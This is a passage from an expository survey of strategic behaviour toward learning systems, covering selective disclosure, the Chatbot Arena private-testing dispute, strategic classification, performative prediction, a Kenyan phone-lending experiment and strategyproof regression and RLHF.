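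The simulated borrowers in the credit experiments never made such errors. A truthful rule also helps people who might make them, because they can send everything without guessing how the college will interpret a score, provided they believe the college's assurance that this cannot hurt them.

### Showing the best of many tries

So far the agent has had a fixed set of facts. An agent may also be able to generate new results, by retaking a test or rerunning an experiment, and show only the best. Suppose that each result equals the true value plus normal noise, and that nothing else changes between tries. The best result is then too high, by an amount that depends on the number of tries:

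| Number of tries | Average excess of the best result, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

The figure for two tries is 0.56, as in Roy's village, and for the same reason. A reader who knows there were ten tries can subtract 1.54 standard errors from the best result and get an estimate that is right on average. If an agent reports the best three results out of ten, their average is still 1.07 standard deviations too high.

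Milgrom also analysed this case, with a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N facts. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. The buyer needs to know N to do this. In practice, a reader often sees one good result without knowing whether it is the only one or the best of fifty. This also makes it harder to correct published benchmark tables, like those to which Howe fitted the Heckman correction.

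Unravelling could in principle reveal how many times an agent tried, but only if someone can check what the agent says. An agent who had tried only once would say so, and readers would become suspicious of anyone who did not. Medical researchers make such claims checkable by registering trials before they start, which gives readers a list of studies whose results should exist.

### Telling good sources from bad ones

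Sometimes a reader only wants to know whether a source is good. Suppose that each paper from a good research group has a 20 per cent chance of being strong, each paper from a weak group has a 10 per cent chance, and each group has written 50 papers. Looking at three papers the group chooses hardly helps, because even a weak group has at least three strong papers 89 per cent of the time. Asking for eight strong papers works much better, because a group cannot increase its number of strong papers by hiding weak ones. A good group has at least eight strong papers 81 per cent of the time, and a weak group 12 per cent of the time.

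The test again depends on knowing the number of tries. A weak group that had written 100 papers could supply eight strong ones 79 per cent of the time. The reader's time also matters, since someone who can read only three papers cannot ask for eight. *When Samples Are Strategically Selected* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2019) develops a general theory of such problems, in which the reader may be able to inspect only a limited number of samples and has to rely on the source to pick them.

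A companion paper from the same year, *Distinguishing Distributions When Samples Are Strategically Transformed*, lets the source alter samples as well, and works out exactly when a reader can still tell good sources from bad. The reader can't tell them apart if a bad source can always make its samples look like a good source's. For example, suppose half the students at a good school score high on a test and the rest never take it, while at a bad school half score high and half score low. If schools may leave out scores, the bad school can omit the low ones, and its student files will look exactly like the good school's, however many the reader examines.

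The reverse task, identifying the school with low scores, is easy because that school can show its low scores and the other school has none. The source that deserves acceptance must be able to do something the other source cannot imitate, so a statistical difference between the two is not enough.

### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, under which a model with score R_i beats one with score R_j with probability

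1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64 per cent of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some developers had tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under code names and then published the score of only one. The researchers collected 5,864 pairs of answers between January and March 2025, asking each model who had made it. They found 7 private models from Amazon, 10 from Google and, in the weeks before the release of Llama 4, 27 from Meta. A separate leaderboard for image tasks had another 16 from Meta. Most of these attributions rely on the models' own replies, so some may be wrong. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

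Singh and colleagues argue that publishing the best of several scores breaks the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that votes are an unbiased sample of each model's performance. The votes on any one private version may be fair, but the highest of several estimates is on average too high. To illustrate the effect, they drew scores for simulated versions from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200 and recorded the highest. Ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, but an appendix to the paper gives the gain as 50 points for 20 versions.

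They also ran a live test in which they submitted two identical copies of one model to the site. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies had margins of error of about 27 and 20 points, which the paper had left out, and that the intervals overlapped. With those margins, two identical models would differ by about 14 points on average, so a gap of 17 points is not evidence that the site rates identical models inconsistently. The complaint about selection remains, because a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

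### Picking luck and picking a better model

The organisers' main objection, published in a technical note called *Feedback on Figure 7*, is that the simulation's result depends entirely on the spread the researchers chose for the scores. A gain of 100 points from ten versions implies a standard deviation of 65 points, and a gain of 50 from 20 versions implies 27. They also object that the simulation mixes gains from luck, which are errors, with gains from choosing a better model. If the versions differ in quality, picking the highest score mostly picks a better model, and the organisers consider it part of a benchmark's job to help with that.

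The formulas in the paper's appendix make it possible to separate the two. After n votes, a score has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The results for the best of ten versions are as follows:

| Spread of true quality among versions | Average gain in the published score | Part that is real | Part that is luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical versions) | 10 points | 0 | 10 |
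| Standard deviation of 20 points | 32 points | 29 | 3 |

When the versions differ in quality, the choice depends more on quality and less on noise, so luck adds less to the score even though the total gain is larger. For 50 identical versions, the same arithmetic gives 14 points. The organisers' simulation, which started from real votes, gave 11. The organisers are right that 100 points is much too high as an estimate of only how far a published score overstates the chosen model's quality.

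The real part of the gain can still make a ranking misleading. If one developer may choose among 27 versions and another submits only one, the first will tend to rank higher even when its models are no better on average. The chosen version is also better only at winning votes on Arena. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena conversations from 0 to 70 per cent increased the win rate on 500 Arena prompts from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, while the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent. Arena objects that the experiment does not measure human votes, because an AI model judged the answers to those 500 prompts.

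Llama 4 illustrates the risk. The version that reached second place in April 2025 was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation. The released version later came in around 32nd. The organisers announced that they were changing their rules to avoid such confusion (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Fresh votes and the new policy

Votes cast after a developer chooses a version are unaffected by its luck in earlier testing, so they give an unbiased score for that version. The organisers rely on this when they say that the selection bias tends to zero. The bias disappears faster if the site discards the old votes. If a model has 3,000 votes from private testing and gets 2,000 more after release, a score that pools them still contains 60 per cent of the original bias, while a score based only on the new votes contains none.

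The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Arena says that it published a policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It nevertheless promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several versions. Singh and colleagues had seen no private models from academic laboratories. They asked the site to publish every private score permanently and to limit the number of versions a developer can test, for example to three at a time.

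Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force at the end of April 2026, adopts neither proposal. It lets every developer test several unreleased versions, subject to capacity. Arena shares the results privately, and the developer may withdraw a version before testing is complete. If the developer releases a tested version, Arena marks its score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes. A developer that asks for a score before public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

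Some rules are stricter for public models. For example, a developer cannot stop a public model's test once it has begun. A rating also requires at least 1,000 votes, though most models get more, according to the policy. At 1,000 votes the standard error is 11 points, so the highest-rated of ten identical versions would start with an average advantage of 17 points.

The preliminary label addresses scores that are high by luck, at least if the new votes eventually outnumber the old. But it doesn't show how many versions a developer tried, so readers cannot judge how much of a high rank comes from having had more attempts. Arena knows that number and could publish it beside each score. Arena may have a commercial reason not to annoy developers, since Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that its paid evaluation service had reached an annualised revenue of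 $100 million by June 2026.

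## Agents who change their features, or stay away, because of the model

Besides withholding data, people can change many of the features that models use by spending money or effort. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that notices pupils do better if their parents own many books. If the school starts admitting children on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books.

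### Anticipating the response

In *strategic classification*, as Hardt and colleagues define it, the learner publishes a classifier f, and each person then changes their features from x to x′, at a cost c(x, x′), so as to maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

The learner wants decisions that are correct for each person's original features.

Suppose that, without coaching, 1,000 college applicants would have test scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that the 400 who would score at least 60 are qualified. Admission is worth 1 to each applicant. Coaching costs 0.1 per point and raises the score without making anyone a better student, so applicants will buy up to 10 points if that gets them in. If the college sets its threshold at 60, everyone whose original score was above 50 gets in, including 100 unqualified applicants. If it raises the threshold to 70, only those whose original score was at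 least 60 get in. In general, if each point costs c, applicants will buy up to 1/c points, and raising the threshold by 1/c admits the same people who would have been admitted without coaching.

The higher threshold makes qualified applicants pay for coaching. The 100 whose original scores were between 60 and 70 now have to buy an average of 5 points each, which costs them half the value of admission. When the threshold was 60, the unqualified applicants bought the coaching.

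The problem is harder with several features. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient learning algorithm for *separable* costs, which have the form max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)), so that the old and new features contribute separately. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls separable costs unrealistic, because they imply that for any two sets of features, changing one into the other is free in at least one direction. For example, if one applicant has good grades and few books and another has poor grades and many books, at least one of them could match the other at no cost. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, is hard to find.

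### When some people can game more cheaply

Now suppose that half the applicants at every score pay only 0.05 per point, perhaps because they have a tutor in the family. They can gain up to 20 points.

| Threshold | Unqualified applicants accepted | Qualified applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 150 | 0 |
| 70 | 50 | 0 |
| 75 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 | 0 | 50 |

The college makes at least 50 mistakes whatever threshold it sets. The total is the same for any threshold between 70 and 80, but as the threshold rises, the college wrongly admits fewer applicants and wrongly rejects more. The qualified applicants it rejects are all people for whom coaching is expensive. At a threshold of 80, they need an original score of 70 to get in, while applicants with cheap coaching need only 60.

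*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies a general version of this problem. People differ in their natural action, what they would do without an incentive, and in their gaming ability, how easily they can go beyond that. An observer who sees a high score can't tell which of the two produced it. As the incentive grows, the observer learns more from the score about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

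Suppose a college awards each student a scholarship equal to their predicted ability, and the prediction gives a weight b to a test score. If each extra point is harder to gain than the last, in the way economists usually assume (quadratic costs), a student adds b × g points, where g is their gaming ability. If ability has a variance of 1, g has a variance of 2, and the two are unrelated, the recorded score has a variance of 1 + 2b². At a weight of 0.5, ability accounts for 67 per cent of the variation in scores. If a second college starts awarding scholarships by the same formula, each point is worth twice as much to students, and ability accounts for only 33 per cent. Frankel and Kartik describe this externality, in which showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the existing observers.

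### Retraining

A correction fitted to last year's data fails here, as in the earlier example of two tests, because the selection rule changes with the learner's own model. If everyone pays 0.1 per point and the threshold is 60, applicants who record exactly 60 had original scores between 50 and 60. If the college raises the threshold to 65, those who record exactly 65 had original scores between 55 and 65.

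The college could instead keep retraining. Suppose it raises the threshold by a point whenever most of the applicants recorded exactly at the threshold turn out to be unqualified. With the threshold at 60, all 100 of them are unqualified, and with it at 61, 90 are. The college stops at 65, where half are qualified, and goes on accepting 50 unqualified applicants a year. A threshold of 70 would make no mistakes, but the college can't tell that from its data.

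Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a framework for models that change the data they predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and distinguish two goals:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model produces. Retraining then returns the same model.
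- A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when the learner judges every model on the data which that model would itself produce.

In the college example, the stable value is 65 and the optimal value is 70. The scholarship example shows how the two can differ when gaming ability varies. The table assumes that the college always adjusts the formula's constant term so that predictions are right on average.

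| Rule | Weight on the score | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Best weight if nobody games | 1 | 2.00 |
| Stable point of retraining | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Optimal weight | 0.50 | 0.375 |

Retraining puts too much weight on the score because it takes the current amount of gaming as given, whereas a lower weight would also reduce gaming. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), also by Frankel and Kartik, therefore advises the learner to commit to a flatter rule than the one retraining would reach. Keeping to that rule takes discipline, since if the college uses the optimal weight of 0.5, a regression on the resulting data will give 0.67. A small bank among many has even more reason to switch to the regression's weight, because its own rule hardly affects how borrowers behave.

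Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

1. The loss is strongly convex in the parameters, with curvature of at least γ, so a small change in the data can't move the best model far.
2. The gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most β as the parameters or the data change.
3. A change of one unit in the parameters moves the data by at most ε on average, and ε is less than γ/β.

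Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. In the scholarship example, it converges only if the variance of gaming ability is at most 4. With a variance of 10, the weight ends up alternating between 0.89 and 0.11. The same kind of cycle occurred when a college retrained on the files of applicants who hid their SAT scores.

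Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated a three-feature case, chosen to make manipulation harmful to the learner. Ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people changed their features in response. After 1,000 rounds of retraining, the error in use still alternated between about 8,400 and 1,100, although each new rule fitted its own training data well. A rule fitted to account for the response had an error of 6.9.

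Later work weakens the conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) requires the loss to be strongly convex only in the model's predictions, a condition squared error meets even when the model is a neural network, but it assumes a stricter limit on how much the data may change. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the first guarantees that hold however the data change in response to the model. They apply to algorithms whose average loss comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight, and the stable solution may be a random mixture of several models.

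Even an optimal model may be undesirable if its predictions affect outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues mention a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. In a numerical version of one of their examples, 70 per cent of risky borrowers would default if the bank treated everyone alike. At the stable point, the bank predicts a default rate of 75 per cent, and 75 per cent default. At the optimum, it predicts 83 per cent, and 77 per cent default. The optimal model's predictions are too high, but its squared error is lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because it makes borrowers' behaviour more predictable.

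A learner that retrains can also do better with a more limited model. If the college's software allowed no weight above 0.5, retraining would stop at 0.5, with a lower error than if the software could choose any weight. *Rethinking Scaling Laws for Learning in Strategic Environments* (Handina and Mazumdar, 2024) shows that a more expressive class of models can lead to worse results when agents respond to the model, even with unlimited data.

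Retraining is even riskier if the model labels its own new data, as it sometimes does when human labels are expensive. A college that did this with a threshold of 60 would label all 500 accepted applicants as qualified, find no errors and keep the threshold. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) finds that repeatedly retraining this way tends to raise the acceptance rate, while the share of people who are actually qualified may fall.

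### Gaming and real improvement

Coaching changes only an applicant's score. Suppose applicants could also study, which makes them better students and costs 0.125 per point. They would still choose coaching because it costs less. If the college redesigns the test so that coaching costs 0.2 per point, they study instead, and will gain up to 8 points to get in. With a threshold of 60, the 80 applicants who started between 52 and 60 become qualified and get in. If the college had also raised its threshold to 70 to allow for gaming, it would reject all 80, along with the 20 applicants who started between 60 and 62.

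The right adjustment therefore depends on the causal question of whether changing the feature also changes the outcome. Hardt and colleagues leave this question out by judging every decision against the original features. One remedy is to use only features that affect the outcome, such as knowledge of the subject, so that any effort people make goes into improvement. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), an earlier version of the Björkegren paper, notes that this can make predictions less accurate, because it excludes features that predict the outcome but don't affect it.

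### The Kenya experiment

To anticipate gaming, a learner has to know what it costs. Björkegren and colleagues measured these costs in Kenya, where many lenders decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. Working with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 people who agreed to install an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid weekly rewards instead. The experiment had three stages:

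1. In control weeks, participants got a fixed payment, which showed how they normally used their phones.
2. In other weeks, the app offered each person a randomly chosen reward or penalty for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call.
3. Finally, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had some characteristic, such as a high income. Some saw only this offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator for working out their reward.

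The researchers used the second stage to estimate how hard it is for people to change different behaviours. By their estimates, a reward of one cent per text leads people to send about 29 more texts a week, while the same reward per call leads to only about 2 more calls. Incoming calls are harder to increase than outgoing ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

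The researchers used these estimates to train what they call a strategy-robust rule. Ordinary regression chooses a constant a and weights b to minimise the average of (y − a − b·x)². The robust version replaces each person's normal behaviour x with the behaviour they would show under the rule. With a single feature of cost c, it minimises the average of

(y − a − b·(x + b/c))²

The standard rule used LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks weights and drops weak predictors. To predict income, it deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each one received. The robust rule deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent, gave no weight to the total number received, and deducted 0.12 cents for each evening text, which is harder to manipulate. The table shows the typical error in the payments (root mean squared error) across all the characteristics.

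| Rule | Formula secret | Formula published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23 per cent (standard error 5.9 percentage points). A published robust rule had an error 9.3 per cent higher than that of the secret standard rule (standard error 4.2 points) and 11 per cent higher than that of the secret robust rule. The estimates changed between versions of the paper. The 2020 version of *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* gave 23 per cent for the standard rule and about 8 per cent for the robust one, and the 2023 version gave 17 and 6 per cent.

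When published, the robust rule has a statistically significant advantage across all the characteristics together, but not for income alone. Phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence, so even without gaming, predictions of these two were little better than paying everyone the same. The experiment is better evidence about how people respond to a formula than about how useful such formulas are.

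Few organisations could run such an experiment before launching a model, so Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations reported in an online appendix from August 2026, rules based on the guesses still recovered most of the benefit for income. They cut the error of a published rule from $3.88 to $3.64, compared with $3.59 for rules based on the measured costs. The guesses made no difference for intelligence.

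### Deciding whether to apply

A person can also respond to a model by staying away. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) studies a firm that screens job candidates with a classifier. The firm gives those who pass the screening an accurate test, such as a trial period, and hires everyone who proves to be qualified. Being hired is worth 1 to a candidate, and taking the test costs them c. Candidates don't know whether they are qualified or whether they will pass the screening. But for each group of candidates, the firm publishes the classifier's *precision*, which is the share of those passing the screening who are qualified.

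A candidate whom the classifier rejects loses nothing, so the decision to apply depends only on the expected gain from passing. That gain is the group's precision minus c, and the candidate applies if it is not negative. Suppose c is 0.7. If 80 per cent of those who pass from one group are qualified, and 60 per cent from another, everyone in the first group applies and nobody in the second does, not even those who would have been hired.

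The classifier therefore shapes its own applicant pool. Because the firm measures accuracy only on people who apply, it can perversely improve its accuracy by discouraging people from applying. If 40 per cent of a group are qualified and the classifier passes everyone in it, the group's precision is 40 per cent and nobody applies, so the firm's errors on the unqualified members don't count. Horowitz and colleagues prove that if the share of qualified people is below c in every group, and the classifier can treat groups differently, the most accurate classifier leaves only one group applying, the one whose members the firm can classify most accurately.

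Their training method takes this response into account:

1. Estimate each group's precision from the model's predicted probabilities, because yes-or-no decisions have no useful gradient. A correction term offsets the bias that this introduces.
2. Convert the precision into a weight between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the group would clearly apply and close to 0 if it would clearly stay away.
3. Multiply the loss on each example by its group's weight, and take a gradient step that allows for the model's effect on the weights.
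4. Add a penalty that discourages models under which no group applies.

They tested it on two public data sets with simulated candidates. They used race to define 4 groups in census data and occupation to define 10 groups in data from a bank. The table shows accuracy among those who applied, with the average number of groups applying in brackets.

| Training | Census, c = 0.7 | Census, c = 0.8 | Bank, c = 0.7 | Bank, c = 0.8 |
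|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.2% (3.0) | 87.8% (0.1) | 80.9% (5.4) | No applicants |
| Standard, with the threshold adjusted for self-selection | 87.4% (2.1) | 90.1% (1.2) | 90.0% (1.5) | 86.4% (2.4) |
| Full method | 91.1% (1.1) | 90.5% (1.0) | 90.1% (1.8) | 88.7% (1.1) |
| Full method, with similar pass rates for all groups | 86.5% (0.6) | 88.5% (0.4) | 87.3% (0.9) | 88.2% (1.3) |

The full method was the most accurate in every case, although in two of them it barely beat adjusting the threshold. In the census data, it did so by deterring about three of the four racial groups from applying, so accuracy among applicants is a poor goal when it matters who applies.

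Horowitz and colleagues propose limiting the firm's power by requiring it to pass the same share of every group. They argue that groups would then apply in order of their share of qualified people, whatever classifier the firm used, and that a government could subsidise the test for groups it wanted to encourage. But equal pass rates alone don't guarantee this order. Suppose the firm passes 40 per cent of each of two groups. In the first, half the people are qualified but the firm picks at random, so its precision is 50 per cent. In the second, 40 per cent are qualified and the firm picks exactly those people, so its precision is 100 per cent. With c at 0.7, only the second group applies. The order holds if the classifier also passes qualified people at the same rate in every group.

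### People who respond imperfectly

The college example assumes that all applicants know the threshold and buy exactly the points they need. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt criticise this assumption in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021). With a threshold of 70, the assumption implies that nobody has a recorded score between 60 and 70 and many people score exactly 70, a pattern rarely seen in real data.

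Jagadeesan and colleagues also show that stable rules can disappear if even a few people don't game. Suppose one applicant in ten never buys coaching. With the threshold at 70, the only recorded scores between 60 and 70 belong to such people, all of them qualified, so retraining lowers the threshold to 60. Then 90 unqualified applicants get in by buying coaching, and retraining raises the threshold again, so no threshold is stable. A college that commits to 70 wrongly rejects only 10 people, so it should keep that threshold even though retraining would lower it. But if more than half of applicants never gamed, the best threshold would be 60. A college that assumed everyone games would then reject many qualified people for no benefit, and make others pay for coaching. They suggest modelling responses as noisy, which spreads out the scores bunched at the threshold and can restore a stable rule.

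Other researchers do not assume they know how people respond. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the learner knows neither people's original features nor their costs of changing them, which may differ from person to person. It tries a sequence of classifiers and learns from the responses. Hardt and colleagues tested their own method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, using deliberately somewhat inaccurate assumptions about the costs and the amount of gaming. The method still beat a standard classifier, even when there was only a little gaming.

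The Kenyan participants gamed the formula imperfectly. When it was secret, 61 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the wrong direction for earning a reward, but when it was public, 75 per cent went in the right direction. The researchers' model had predicted that publishing the standard formula would raise its error to $7.78. The actual error was $4.64, so people exploited the formula much less than expected. For the robust rule, the predicted error was $4.02 and the actual error was $4.13. The robust rule gave people less to exploit, so its performance depended less on how well the researchers had predicted their behaviour.

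## Agents who misreport data or preferences to steer what is learned

A council asks three residents how many hours a day a library should open, and plans to use the average answer. The residents want 2, 4 and 9 hours, which average 5. The third resident can get 9 hours by answering 21, since 2, 4 and 21 average 9. If the council uses the median instead, honest answers give 4, and the third resident cannot raise it. Any answer above 4 leaves the median at 4, and any answer below 4 would lower it. A learning rule is *strategyproof* if honest reporting is each agent's best choice whatever the others report, as it is with the median here.

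The other residents can exaggerate too. If the council uses the average but accepts only answers from 0 to 10, the residents end up answering 0, 2 and 10, and none of them can then gain by changing their answer. Those answers average 4, the same as the median of the honest ones, but the council has not learned what any resident wants.

The median is somewhat less accurate than the average. The squared distances from the residents' ideal values add up to 29 at the median and 26 at the average. The difference is largest when opinion is almost evenly split. If 51 people want 0 and 50 want 1, the squared distances add up to 50 at the median and about 25 at the average.

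### Regression and classification

Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, extended this problem to models with inputs. One of their examples is the fashion chain Zara, which predicted each store's demand partly from its manager's requests. They quote researchers who believed that managers often asked for more than they needed when they suspected a popular item was running short.

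In the simplest version, each agent has one publicly known input x, reports a private label y, and wants the prediction at x to be close to the true y. If the learner minimises the sum of absolute errors, with a fixed way of breaking ties, any group of agents that changes the fit by lying leaves at least one of the liars worse off. The median is a special case, because it is the constant with the smallest total absolute error. Under absolute error, a label's pull on the fit does not depend on its distance, so an agent whose label is already above the fit gains nothing by reporting a higher one. Under squared error, the pull grows with distance, and Dekel and colleagues prove that every agent whose prediction is off can improve it by lying, provided the model can produce the agents' true labels.

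Strategyproof regression increases squared error, just as the median does. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, showed that no strategyproof rule can guarantee less than twice the minimum squared error, so agents can manipulate any rule close to ordinary least squares. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, found that the best possible guarantee is d + 1 times the minimum for a model with d coefficients, or three times for a straight line with an intercept. Their rule minimises a weighted sum of absolute errors, with more weight on inputs where the model's prediction can change more easily. The weights depend only on the public inputs, so agents cannot influence them.

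Choosing at random can remove the incentive to exaggerate with a smaller worst-case error than the median. Suppose the council tosses a coin, and uses the average if it lands heads and one randomly chosen resident's answer if it lands tails. If the third resident answers 12 instead of 9, heads gives a result 1 hour closer to their ideal. But there is a one in six chance that the council uses their own answer, which is now 3 hours too high. The expected gain and loss are both half an hour, so the resident gains nothing on average by exaggerating. The expected squared error under this rule is 1.5 times the minimum, while the median's can be up to 2 times the minimum. In the library example, the median still does better, with a squared error of 29 compared with an expected 39 for the random rule.

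Huang and colleagues generalise the coin toss to regression and keep the expected error below twice the minimum for any number of coefficients. This works only if agents care about the expected size of the error. A resident who cares instead about the squared error, which gives large errors more weight, would do best to answer 12. For such agents, randomising does not improve on d + 1.

Honesty is harder to ensure when agents hold several data points. Suppose agent A has the labels 0, 0 and 10, agent B has 6 and 6, and the learner uses the median of all five, which is 6. A's total absolute error is then 16. If A reports 0 three times, the median drops to 0 and A's error falls to 10. Dekel and colleagues remove this incentive to lie by replacing all of an agent's labels with that agent's own median before taking the overall median. Truthful reports then produce the 0 that A wants. The total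 error for both agents is 22, whereas the best constant, 6, would give 16. In the worst case this rule triples the minimum total error, and no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a smaller factor.

A learner with some independent information can do better. Zara's warehouses, for example, could have made their own rough forecasts. *Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (Balkanski and Zhu, 2025) adds copies of such a forecast to the agents' labels before taking the median. The number of copies is fixed in advance, so agents still have no reason to lie. With one copy for every three labels, the error is at most 2 times the minimum if the forecast is right and at most 5 times if it is badly wrong. With three copies for every five labels, the limits are 1.5 and 9.

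Advice does not help much with classification, where the learner chooses one of several complete sets of yes-or-no labels. The same method works when there are only two sets, but Balkanski and Zhu prove that with three or more, any deterministic strategyproof rule that makes good use of correct advice can do arbitrarily badly when the advice is wrong. Numbers have an order, so an agent who wants a higher result always wants to push it up, but three sets of labels may have none, and an agent may gain by supporting its second choice to defeat its third.

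### Lying to a learner with the same goal

So far the agents have disagreed about what the learner should do. *The Model Selection Curse* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2018) shows that a person may gain by lying even to a learner designed only to serve them well. The cause is model selection, in which a procedure such as LASSO drops variables whose estimated effect is small.

Suppose the operator of a website wants to show each visitor the right amount of political news. On some scale, the ideal amount is 1 for people who have visited a certain other site and 0 for everyone else. The operator does not know these values but has one noisy measurement of each. Each measurement is 1 too low with 75 per cent probability and 3 too high with 25 per cent probability, so the errors average zero. To avoid fitting noise, the operator uses a visitor's history only if the two measurements differ by at least 4.

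The website uses the cookie only when the measurement is 4 for people who visited the site and −1 for the others. It then shows 4 to someone whose browser has a cookie from the site and −1 to someone who has deleted it. The ideal for someone who visited the site is 1, so deleting the cookie reduces the error from 3 to 2. In all other cases the website ignores the cookie, so deleting it has no effect. The person's report therefore matters only when noise has exaggerated the effect of visiting the site.

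Eliaz and Spiegler prove that the problem disappears if the noise is symmetric. It also disappears if there is no noise, or if the website keeps every variable and has equally many measurements from each group. If the noise is skewed and the threshold stays fixed, the problem can persist however large the sample is. But their condition for this example requires the true effect to be less than half the threshold. In a large sample, the website would then almost never use the variable, so the person would gain very little by lying.

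### Strategic labelers in learning from human feedback

Most developers of chatbots train them partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They ask people, called labelers, which of two answers to the same prompt is better. They then fit a reward model to these comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula that Chatbot Arena uses to rank models. The reward model gives every answer a score, and the developers train the chatbot to give answers with high scores. Users who volunteer ratings may be unrepresentative, and labelers who want to change the chatbot's behaviour can give false answers. Labelers can also overstate how much they value a trait such as friendliness by always picking the friendlier answer, because the formula treats them as valuing friendliness more than a labeler who picks it 60 per cent of the time.

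*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the developer wants to maximise the labelers' total reward. Its smallest example has two labelers and two possible answers, each with two features, which we can call detail and friendliness. Answer A scores 1/2 on both features, and answer B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on friendliness. Labeler 1 cares only about detail, and labeler 2 only about friendliness.

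| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1's true reward | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2's true reward | 1/2 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 1's reward if they pretend to dislike friendliness | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total that the developer then sees | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both labelers are honest, the chatbot learns to give answer A. If labeler 1 instead compares answers as though they disliked friendliness as much as they liked detail, the chatbot learns to give answer B. Labeler 1's reward then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, labeler 2's falls from 1/2 to 0, and the sum of their true rewards falls from 1 to 3/4.

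The damage can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a case in which all labelers but one strongly prefer answer A, and the last slightly prefers B. Answer B has a feature that nobody cares about. By pretending to care strongly about that feature, the last labeler makes the chatbot give B, which destroys almost all of the total reward.

### Why strategyproof methods can do badly

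Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total reward, even with unlimited data. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings of the candidates. If at least three candidates can win and no voter can gain by misreporting their ranking, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning the same voter's first choice always wins.

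The argument for five labelers runs as follows:

1. Take any strategyproof RLHF method and any election with five voters. Turn each candidate into a possible answer with a feature of its own, so that labelers can value the answers independently.
2. Turn each voter into a labeler who gets a reward of 1 from their first choice, 0.99 from their second, and almost nothing from the rest, in the order of their ranking.
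3. Let the candidate whose answer the method picks win the election. A voter who could gain by lying would correspond to a labeler who could gain by lying, so this voting rule is strategyproof.
4. By the theorem, the method either always gives one labeler's favourite answer or never picks more than two of the answers.
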